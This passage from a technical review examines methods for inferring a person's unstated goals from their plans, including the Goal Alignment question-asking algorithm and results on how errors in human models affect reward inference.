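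5. If the total is zero, use the policy. If not, ask the person about the violated candidates, keep those they confirm, drop those they reject, and search again.

The states to visit resemble Tulli and colleagues' bottlenecks, except that they lie on every optimal route instead of every possible route. Step 4 is printed incorrectly. It requires the frequency of visits to each candidate plus its violation to be at least zero, which is true of every policy, including one that never visits the candidate. The zero should be a small positive number.

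The appendix extends the method to people who might expect a good but not optimal policy. A state is then a candidate to avoid if at least one sufficiently probable policy misses it, and a candidate to visit if at least one reaches it. Both lists of candidates grow, and a state can be on both.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the main algorithm on five kinds of grid, using a slightly altered version of each grid as the person's model. In "walkway", for example, the person doesn't know about a moving walkway that the robot can use. The table gives averages for the largest grid of each kind. The last column shows results for a comparison program based on inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward function as evidence of the one the person wants.

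| Grid | States | Questions | Seconds | Expectations broken by the comparison program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 121 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 121 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 144 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 121 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 81 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

Few questions were needed compared with the number of states. A second comparison program, which chooses questions to limit the worst possible regret, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. The last column is harder to interpret because the comparison program left out inverse reward design's central inference and instead rewarded one list of candidates and penalised the other. It also couldn't ask questions.

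The method's policies broke no expectations, but this follows from its assumptions. The robot had the person's exact model, and the answers came from the true list of expectations, not from people. With a wrong model, the robot might calculate that an optimal policy passes through a state the person wants to avoid. It would then remove that state from the list, never ask about it, and perhaps go there. Mechergui and Sreedharan acknowledge that they assume the models are known, and they leave relaxing this assumption to later work.

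### How much a small error matters

No model of a person is exact, so it would help to know whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct answers. The main results come from inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a reward function from behaviour.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They describe a reward function by a list of numbers θ and measure the error in the model of the person by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is zero when the model predicts the exact probabilities of the person's choices, and it grows as the predictions get worse.

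When actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal, a small error in the observer's model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred rewards. However small the model's error is required to be in every state, the squared error in θ, the parameter that describes the rewards, can still be more than half of the largest possible. In one example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether low or high numbers are better. The person behaves as the observer assumes, except that when θ is almost 0 they enormously overvalue a tiny interval around 1. The observer sees them choose 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the person's bias has to fall exactly on the actions that the observer happens to see.

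The encouraging result rules out these cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if a change in θ makes an action less attractive, changing θ further in the same direction can't make it attractive again. The average squared error in θ is then at most

(2/c) × the average error in the model,

where c is a positive constant that measures how strongly the condition holds. Under this condition, improving the model tightens the limit on the error in the inferred rewards.

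The condition can fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not from 4 to 6. In their experiments, however, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. This held for simulated people who underestimated the chance of a move going astray, gave too much weight to immediate rewards, or were still learning the task. It also held when they used Lunar Lander data from ten people and moved the model step by step towards the way those people actually played.

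For false beliefs, they show that the error in the model is at most

2|A|R_max / (1 − γ)² × Δ,

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, γ is the weight on the future, and Δ is the largest difference between the believed and assumed probabilities of what an action will do, added up over all the possible results. This is useful when beliefs are slightly off, such as a 20% chance of slipping instead of 30%. It is little help in the tea task. When actions have certain results, two models either agree about what an action does in a given state or put all the probability on different results, which makes Δ equal to 2, its maximum. By this measure, overlooking the poor leaves is not a small error.

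Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure errors in the reward. Doubling every reward leaves a person's preferences unchanged but can change the reward values a lot, while two reward functions that encode opposite preferences can have very similar values. Skalse and Abate also criticise strong log-concavity as an opaque condition that may not hold in typical cases.

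*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a distance between reward functions that is zero exactly when the two rank all policies in the same order. It defines an assumed model of behaviour as ε-robust to the true one if every reward function that the observer could infer is within ε of the correct one, and if three further conditions hold that exclude special cases. One of these is that the person never behaves in a way that the assumed model makes impossible. The earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) only classified two reward functions as equivalent or not, so it couldn't distinguish small errors from large ones.

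Skalse and Abate use this definition to derive necessary and sufficient conditions for robustness, without assuming log-concavity. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They also cite 2020 work by Freedman and colleagues on mistakes about which options the person was choosing from. Such mistakes can be catastrophic in some cases, and the tea observer makes one when it assumes the person knew about the poor leaves.

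The two papers are consistent, because Hong and colleagues show that the error is limited if a particular condition holds, while Skalse and Abate describe what can happen in general. Neither result applies directly to a list of fluents, where the effect of an error depends on whether it changes the optimal plan for one goal and not for another. Forgetting one tin of leaves can change the odds by a factor of 20, while a large mistake about an action that no relevant plan uses does no harm.

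### Plans chosen to show what the person wants

The observer can be right about the person's beliefs and still misjudge why the person chose the plan. Comparing the plan with an easier one assumes that people prefer to save effort, but someone who knows that a robot is learning from them may do extra work to show it something.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a literal person, who simply pursues the goal, with a pedagogic one, who chooses actions to teach the robot what the goal is. In the paper's example, a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass. If grass and pavement are equally good, the literal person walks on each half the time, while the pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

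The same difference affects the choice between green and black tea. If the person is literal, taking green favours a wish for green over not caring by two to one. A pedagogic person who doesn't care would try not to give that impression. In Milli and Dragan's simplest model, such a person chooses each tea in proportion to the probability that a literal observer would then give to the truth. With equal priors, that observer gives "doesn't care" a probability of 1/3 after green and 1 after black. Such a person therefore takes green only a quarter of the time, and the evidence for a wish for green becomes four to one. If the observer assumes the person is pedagogic but they are in fact literal, that ratio is twice what it should be.

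A plan can also cost more because the person is teaching the robot. In the version that Milli and Dragan use for their experiment, the person receives a bonus of κ times the increase in the robot's belief in the right answer. If κ is 10, a step that costs one point is worth taking whenever it raises that belief by more than 0.1. A cost-gap observer would infer that the person wants whatever the extra step achieves. If someone walks across the grass to show that it is allowed, the observer would infer that they want the robot to walk on grass.

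Which assumption is safer? Call the literal and pedagogic people H₀ and H₁, let R₀ and R₁ be robots that respond as well as possible to each, and let U be how well a pair does. Milli and Dragan prove that

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, and the last holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The middle one holds because the pedagogic person does at least as well with R₀ as the literal person does. So interpreting a pedagogic person literally never does worse than interpreting a literal person as pedagogic.

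They checked this with data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through coloured grids. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the player two points, so a program had to distinguish eight possibilities. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others knew that a learner would see their path and earn them a bonus. The second group often visited several safe colours and looped on safe tiles. As the proof predicts, the program did worse when it assumed the first group was teaching than when it assumed the second group was not.

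The program also did no better with the pedagogic assumption when people really were teaching. The literal assumption did slightly better, but not by a statistically significant margin. Milli and Dragan suggest that people differ in how much they teach, but letting the program estimate this for each person made no difference. So an observer with no good evidence of teaching should probably assume the person is literal, while treating repeated or roundabout steps as a possible demonstration.

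### Signs of a wrong model

The observer can catch some errors by simulating the plan. The person presumably thinks the plan works, so in the person's model it should run to the end and achieve the stated goal. If the observer assumes the person knows the robot can't climb, the ladder plan fails at its third step, and the observer should revise that assumption before computing any scores.

A plan can also run successfully but fit every goal badly. The observer can test this by comparing the plan's cost with the optimal cost of achieving everything it achieved. In the tea task, both are 6. If the person's plan also rinsed the leaves three times, and the model had no fluent for rinsing, three units of its cost would be unexplained whatever the goal. The person may have made a planning mistake, may think the leaves need rinsing three times, or may want them rinsed for a reason the model can't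 express.

Neither test would catch the error about the poor leaves. If the observer wrongly assumes the person knows about them, the plan still runs, and a wish for good leaves still explains the whole gap.

That error is more likely to appear in predictions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tests how well an inferred reward and planner predict someone's actions in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. The observer could also predict what the tea drinker will do once the poor leaves are in plain sight on the counter. Someone who wants good leaves should still ask for the ladder, while someone who wants any tea and had overlooked the poor leaves should no longer ask for it. But a correct prediction doesn't prove that the model is right, since Milli and Dragan found that a model can predict people's actions better and still lead to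 worse inferences about what they want.

The observer can also repeat the calculation with each plausible version of the person's beliefs. Boiled water keeps its prior probability whether or not the person knew about the poor leaves. The probability of good leaves is 0.10 in one case and 0.69 in the other, so the observer needs to find out whether the person knew before relying on either figure.

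## Asking the person, and when to stop

An observer who can't tell what a plan was for can ask the person who made it, but should ask as few questions as possible because they take up the person's time. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's Goal Alignment algorithm, the robot uses the fluent score to help decide what to ask first, and it stops asking once it has either found a plan that is certain to satisfy the person or determined that none exists.

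### Questions a person can answer

Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that asking the person whether they want anything else is bound to fail, because people also leave out what they take for granted, such as the water in the tea, and will honestly reply that they want nothing else. The robot should instead ask about one fluent at a time, for example "would you mind if the tea was not made with water?" The person then only has to recognise a wish rather than think of it.

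The algorithm treats the person as an oracle, a function that always answers correctly, returning 1 if a fluent belongs to the hidden goal and 0 if it doesn't.

Real people may find this harder than it sounds. Suppose the robot asks whether the tea drinker cares about the ladder. The ladder isn't part of the hidden goal, so the oracle would say no. But someone who thinks the good leaves are out of reach without a ladder may well say yes. The robot, which can't climb, would then give up, even if its arm were long enough to reach the leaves from the floor. A better question is "Would you mind if I got the good leaves without the ladder?", but to ask it the robot must already suspect what the ladder was for.

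### The procedure

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Simulate the person's plan in the person's model and list the fluents that are true at the end.
2. Check whether the robot can achieve the stated goal. If it can't, report that no plan exists.
3. Look for a plan in the robot's own model that achieves everything on the list. If there is one, use it and ask nothing.
4. Otherwise, put the unstated fluents in a queue, in order of the estimated value of asking about them.
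5. Take the next fluent from the queue and ask about it.
6. If the answer is yes, add the fluent to the confirmed ones. If the robot can't achieve all of these together with the stated goal, report that no plan exists.
7. If the answer is no, look for a plan that achieves the stated goal, the confirmed fluents and everything still in the queue. If there is one, use it.
8. If neither check has ended the process, go back to step 5. If the queue is empty, plan for the stated goal and the confirmed fluents.

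Mechergui and Sreedharan describe three conditions for stopping: the robot can't achieve a fluent the person wants, it can't achieve several wanted fluents together, or one plan covers all the confirmed fluents and all those the robot hasn't yet asked about. Step 6 tests for both kinds of failure at once. It doesn't search for a new plan when the person confirms a fluent, because that fluent only moves from the queue to the confirmed list and the set to achieve stays the same.

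In the tea task, suppose the robot has a long arm and can carry a ladder but not climb one. It can achieve every fluent the person expects except "ladder climbed". If it asks about that one and the person says no, it stops asking, because it can achieve all the rest. It never asks about the good leaves, but uses them anyway. It also fetches the ladder and places it by the cupboard, because "ladder at cupboard" is still in the queue. The algorithm reduces the number of questions but not the robot's effort, so the robot takes these two useless steps rather than ask another question.

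The robot's plan may also cause something the person didn't expect and wouldn't want. Adding fluents for negations works here too, but it makes questions more likely. If every fluent had a negation in the model, the robot could avoid asking only if its plan produced exactly the final state the person expected.

### Why it always finds a plan if there is one

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that the algorithm is complete, meaning it finds a suitable plan whenever one exists. The robot drops a fluent only after the person says no to it, so any plan it returns achieves everything the person wants. It reports failure only if it can't achieve the stated goal together with the fluents the person has confirmed. In the worst case, it asks about every fluent and learns the hidden goal exactly.

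This argument holds for any order of questions, so a robot that asked in random order would be just as complete, though it might ask more questions. The argument requires the right model of the person, a planner that finds a plan whenever one exists, and correct answers. If each answer had an independent 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, a robot that asked 14 questions would have a 51% chance of hearing at least one wrong answer.

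They also prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, although the time may grow exponentially. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in that class. Deciding whether a planning problem has a solution is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, and the proof turns any planning problem into a goal alignment problem:

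- the robot's model is the original planning problem, and the hidden goal is its goal;
- the person believes in a single action, with no preconditions, that achieves the whole goal at once;
- the person's plan consists of that action;
- the robot may ask one question for every fluent.

The robot can satisfy the person exactly when the original planning problem has a solution, so a fast method for every goal alignment problem would also solve every planning problem fast. The robot may ask about everything, so the difficulty in this proof comes entirely from planning. The proof doesn't show that choosing good questions is hard in itself.

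### What a question is worth

The estimated value of asking about a fluent f is

V_Q(f) = p × V(yes) + (1 − p) × V(no),

where p is the probability that the person wants f. V(yes) and V(no) measure how certain each answer would leave the robot about whether it can serve the person. Ideally, each would be the probability that the goal is out of reach plus the probability that one plan achieves it. Calculating this exactly would mean testing every set of fluents that the person might want, so Mechergui and Sreedharan use a simpler estimate. Let F̂ be the set of expected fluents that the robot can't achieve together, here called the obstacles. Then:

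- V(yes) is 1 if the robot can't achieve f at all, and otherwise the product of the probabilities of all the obstacles;
- V(no) is the product of the probabilities of all the obstacles except f.

Each product estimates the chance that the person wants every obstacle in it, assuming that the wishes are independent. If f isn't an obstacle, V(yes) and V(no) are equal, so p cancels out and the score of f doesn't affect the order of the questions.

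For an obstacle that the robot can achieve on its own, the value works out as

P × (p + 1/p − 1),

where P is the product for all the obstacles. This gets larger as p gets smaller, so the robot asks first about the obstacle that the person is *least* likely to want.

Suppose a robot can deliver parcel A or parcel B but not both, and the person wants A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The value is 0.168 for asking about A and 0.672 for asking about B. Asking about B first is sensible because the robot will probably hear no and can then deliver A without asking anything else. Starting with B takes 1.2 questions on average, compared with 1.8 for starting with A.

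The robot calculates the values before its first question and never revises them. An answer about one fluent can change the probability of another, as in the earlier example of the deliveries and the log, but the order of the queue stays the same.

### Twenty-five benchmark problems

For the experiment, Mechergui and Sreedharan took five instances each of Blocksworld, Driverlog, Elevators, Logistics and Rover from past planning competitions. They ran every instance ten times, with β set to 1. The hidden goal was the competition goal, and the stated goal left out one of its fluents. The person's model lacked a random selection of the robot's preconditions and delete effects.

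Their hypothesis was that the robot would ask fewer questions, on average, than there were unstated fluents. This is easy to satisfy because the robot never asks about a fluent twice. Any order of questions would satisfy it as long as the robot sometimes stopped early.

The table groups their results by domain. The last three columns cover only the instances in which the robot asked something.

| Domain | Instances without questions | Instances with questions | Unstated fluents | Mean questions, summed | Share asked |
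|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0 | 5 | 29 | 26.0 | 90% |
| Driverlog | 4 | 1 | 23 | 14.1 | 61% |
| Elevators | 3 | 2 | 49 | 20.7 | 42% |
| Logistics | 2 | 3 | 36 | 30.9 | 86% |
| Rover | 4 | 1 | 55 | 29.3 | 53% |
| Total | 13 | 12 | 192 | 121.0 | 63% |

(One Blocksworld instance has a mean of 3.8 questions and a standard deviation of 0. This must be a mistake, since ten equal whole numbers can't average 3.8.)

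In 13 of the 25 instances, the robot could achieve everything the person expected, so it stopped at step 3 and never used the score. Stopping there avoided questions about 406 unstated fluents, which is 85% of the 477 questions the algorithm saved compared with asking about every fluent in all 25 instances. This saving is an advantage of simulating the plan in the person's model and is unrelated to the cost gap. Some combination of stopping early and asking in a good order saved the other 71 questions.

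It is hard to tell how much the order helped, because the algorithm wasn't compared with random order. If there is only one obstacle, a robot that asks about n fluents in random order needs (n + 1)/2 questions on average. That would be 12 for the Driverlog instance (the algorithm needed 14.1), 28 for the Rover instance (29.3), and 13 and 12.5 for the two Elevators instances (14 and 6.7). So if each instance had one obstacle, the algorithm did slightly worse than random order in three and much better in one. But if the robot had to rule out two fluents in Driverlog, random order would take 16 questions on average, and 14.1 would be an improvement. The published results don't give the number of obstacles.

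Mechergui and Sreedharan attribute the small savings in Blocksworld to its small number of fluents, and expect the method to work best on larger problems. Obstacles could also explain the small savings. When the person's model lacks a delete effect, two incompatible facts can both be true in that model at the end of the plan, such as a block being on the table and in the hand. If a domain produces many such pairs, the robot has to ask about several fluents before it can achieve the rest, however large the problem is.

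The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the score finds hidden goals. The hidden goal was the goal of a solvable competition problem, so the robot could always achieve it, and a yes never ended the questioning. The questioning ended only when a no removed a by-product that the robot couldn't achieve. The number of questions therefore measures how quickly the robot ruled out unwanted by-products. The results don't include how often the deleted fluent received the highest score.

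It would have done so every time, at least jointly, if the person's plan was optimal for the full goal. Adding the one deleted fluent back restores that goal, leaving no cost unexplained. Mechergui and Sreedharan generated the plans with the planner Fast Downward, using a search method that guarantees optimal plans. Mechergui's thesis also attributes all the plans to this planner and reports no test with wasteful ones. The simulated people therefore made no planning mistakes, although the score is meant to allow for them. No human participants made plans or answered questions.

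### The tea result

Mechergui and Sreedharan also ran the tea task ten times, and the robot asked 4.2 questions on average, with a maximum of 8. They note that using the ladder is the only obstacle, so a single question would have been enough. If the person says no to the ladder, the robot can achieve everything else, and if the person says yes, the robot can't serve them at all.

The value formula should have put that question first. Call the probability that the person wants the ladder p_L. For the ladder, V(yes) is 1 because the robot can't climb, and V(no) is also 1 because no obstacles are left and a product of no numbers is 1. The question is therefore worth 1, whatever p_L is. Every other question is worth p_L. Using the readings of the fluent score from the earlier tea table, the values are:

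| How the score becomes a probability | Ladder question | Any other question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the total | 1 | 0.41 |
| Bayes' rule, prior 0.2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Bayes' rule, prior 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Raw score used as the probability | 1 | 1 |

Only the last reading produces a tie. The ladder explains the whole cost gap, so its raw score is 1, and every question then looks equally valuable. The raw scores would therefore give a program no basis for starting with the ladder.

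If there were eight unstated fluents and the program broke ties at random, it would ask 4.5 questions on average. The average of ten runs would fall within about 0.7 of that roughly two times in three, so a result of 4.2 is unsurprising. The variation between runs also suggests that ties were broken at random, because the task and the answers were the same each time and a program with a fixed order would have asked the same number of questions in every run.

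This is good evidence that the program didn't reliably ask about the ladder first, but it doesn't prove that raw scores were the cause. A mistake in finding the obstacles or sorting the queue could have the same effect. Also, the figure of 4.5 is right only if there were 8 unstated fluents. If 8 is just the largest number of questions in any of the ten runs, there may have been more fluents, and random order would take longer.

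The tie also doesn't show that the score is useless. The tie would disappear if the program converted scores to probabilities in any way that left some doubt about the ladder. Some obstacles in the benchmark problems may have had raw scores below 1, in which case the scores could still have affected the order.

### Isolating the score's contribution

A fair test would keep the problems, answers and stopping rules the same and change only the probabilities in the value formula. One version of the program would use probabilities from the fluent score, with a stated prior, and the other would give every fluent a probability of 0.5. Both would ask about obstacles first, so any difference in the number of questions would come from the score. Running the same problems with a random order and with the best possible order would show how much the order of questions could reduce that number.

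The tea task couldn't serve as such a test because both versions would start with the ladder. Tulli and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for their method, which asks about states that the person thinks unavoidable. If yes and no are equally likely for every candidate, it is optimal to ask first about any that the robot can't achieve. Until the robot has asked about such a candidate, it can't be sure of having an acceptable plan. A yes ends the search, and a no rules the candidate out. This rule doesn't need a score and would solve the tea task in one question.

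The test therefore needs problems like the two parcels, where several fluents are achievable separately but not together. If the robot assigned the parcels equal probabilities, it would pick one at random and ask 1.5 questions on average, compared with 1.2 if its probabilities were accurate.

With accurate probabilities, it can even be better to ask about the impossible fluent later. Suppose the robot can't climb the ladder and can deliver only one of the two parcels. The person wants the ladder climbed with probability 0.1 and each parcel delivered with probability 0.9. Asking about the ladder first takes 2.71 questions on average. Asking about the deliveries first takes 2.09, because the person will probably say yes to both, which shows that no plan can achieve everything they want. Mechergui and Sreedharan's formula would still put the ladder first. A program that planned the whole sequence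 of questions could make better use of the same probabilities.

The test should also include the conditions that the original experiment left out:

- goals with several unstated fluents;
- wasteful plans, generated with several values of β while the observer keeps its own value fixed;
- errors in the observer's model of the person, especially about options that the person overlooked;
- answers from people, including "I don't know".

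Ten runs per problem would be too few to measure the average number of questions needed when asking in random order. With 25 fluents and one obstacle, the number of questions has a standard deviation of about 7, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of more than 2. Reducing that error to half a question would take about 200 runs.

### What later methods expect people to answer

Later methods make different demands on the person. Tulli and colleagues (2025) keep the yes-or-no oracle. They claim only that people recognise a state they want when asked about it, not that people could list all their unstated wishes in advance. Their simulated person always answers correctly, and they name user studies as a next step. One question for those studies is whether people would accept more questions in return for a more efficient robot.

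Sikes and Sreedharan let language models write their own questions, with no limit on the number. None of the models wrote any unless instructed to. With that instruction, Gemma-4-26B wrote about two questions per problem, Qwen3.5-27B four and Mistral-Small-24B six. Another language model, given the full goal, answered in the person's place. The table shows how often Gemma and Qwen named exactly the right hidden fluents with and without the answers, using the same prompt wording.

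| Domain | Gemma, no answers | Gemma, with answers | Qwen, no answers | Qwen, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 18% | 55% | 27% | 35% |
| Childsnack | 24% | 32% | 25% | 22% |
| Driverlog | 32% | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| Rovers | 29% | 39% | 56% | 52% |
| Satellite | 8% | 9% | 15% | 16% |

The answers helped Gemma a great deal in Blocksworld but did little for Qwen in most domains. They also made both models more likely to add fluents that the person didn't want, which Qwen did in 11% of its responses without the answers and 36% with them. The model playing the person sometimes listed the whole goal, which left nothing to infer, and sometimes gave false information, such as saying that the robot's list of goals was already complete. The simulated person could therefore state the full goal on request, which Mechergui and Sreedharan think people can't do, but it wasn't reliable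 enough to be their oracle.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains a separate component to decide when and what to ask. This component raised the average success rate by 3.7% over the baselines and added 0.3 steps per task. The training reward uses the user's true goal, and the paper acknowledges that real users may give noisy, incomplete or ambiguous answers over several turns.

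A robot can also waste questions on matters the person can't settle. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separates information that the user has, such as a preference, from information that the agent should check in the world, such as whether an action is possible. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act, ask the user or check. In the kitchen, the robot should ask the person whether the quality of the leaves matters, but check for itself whether its arm reaches the top shelf. Goal Alignment doesn't need this choice, because it assumes that the robot's model is correct.

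Methods also differ on when to stop asking. Goal Alignment continues until it is certain, however unlikely the remaining possibilities are. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the value of asking with the expected reward of acting now, averaged over the possible interpretations of the request. The prompt that generates its questions also allows for users who know only part of the context behind their request.

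If there were a 1% chance that the tea drinker wants the ladder climbed for its own sake, the Goal Alignment robot would still ask about it. A robot that weighed asking against acting would ask only if the question were less than a hundredth as bad as getting the tea wrong. Otherwise, it would get the good leaves and make the tea.
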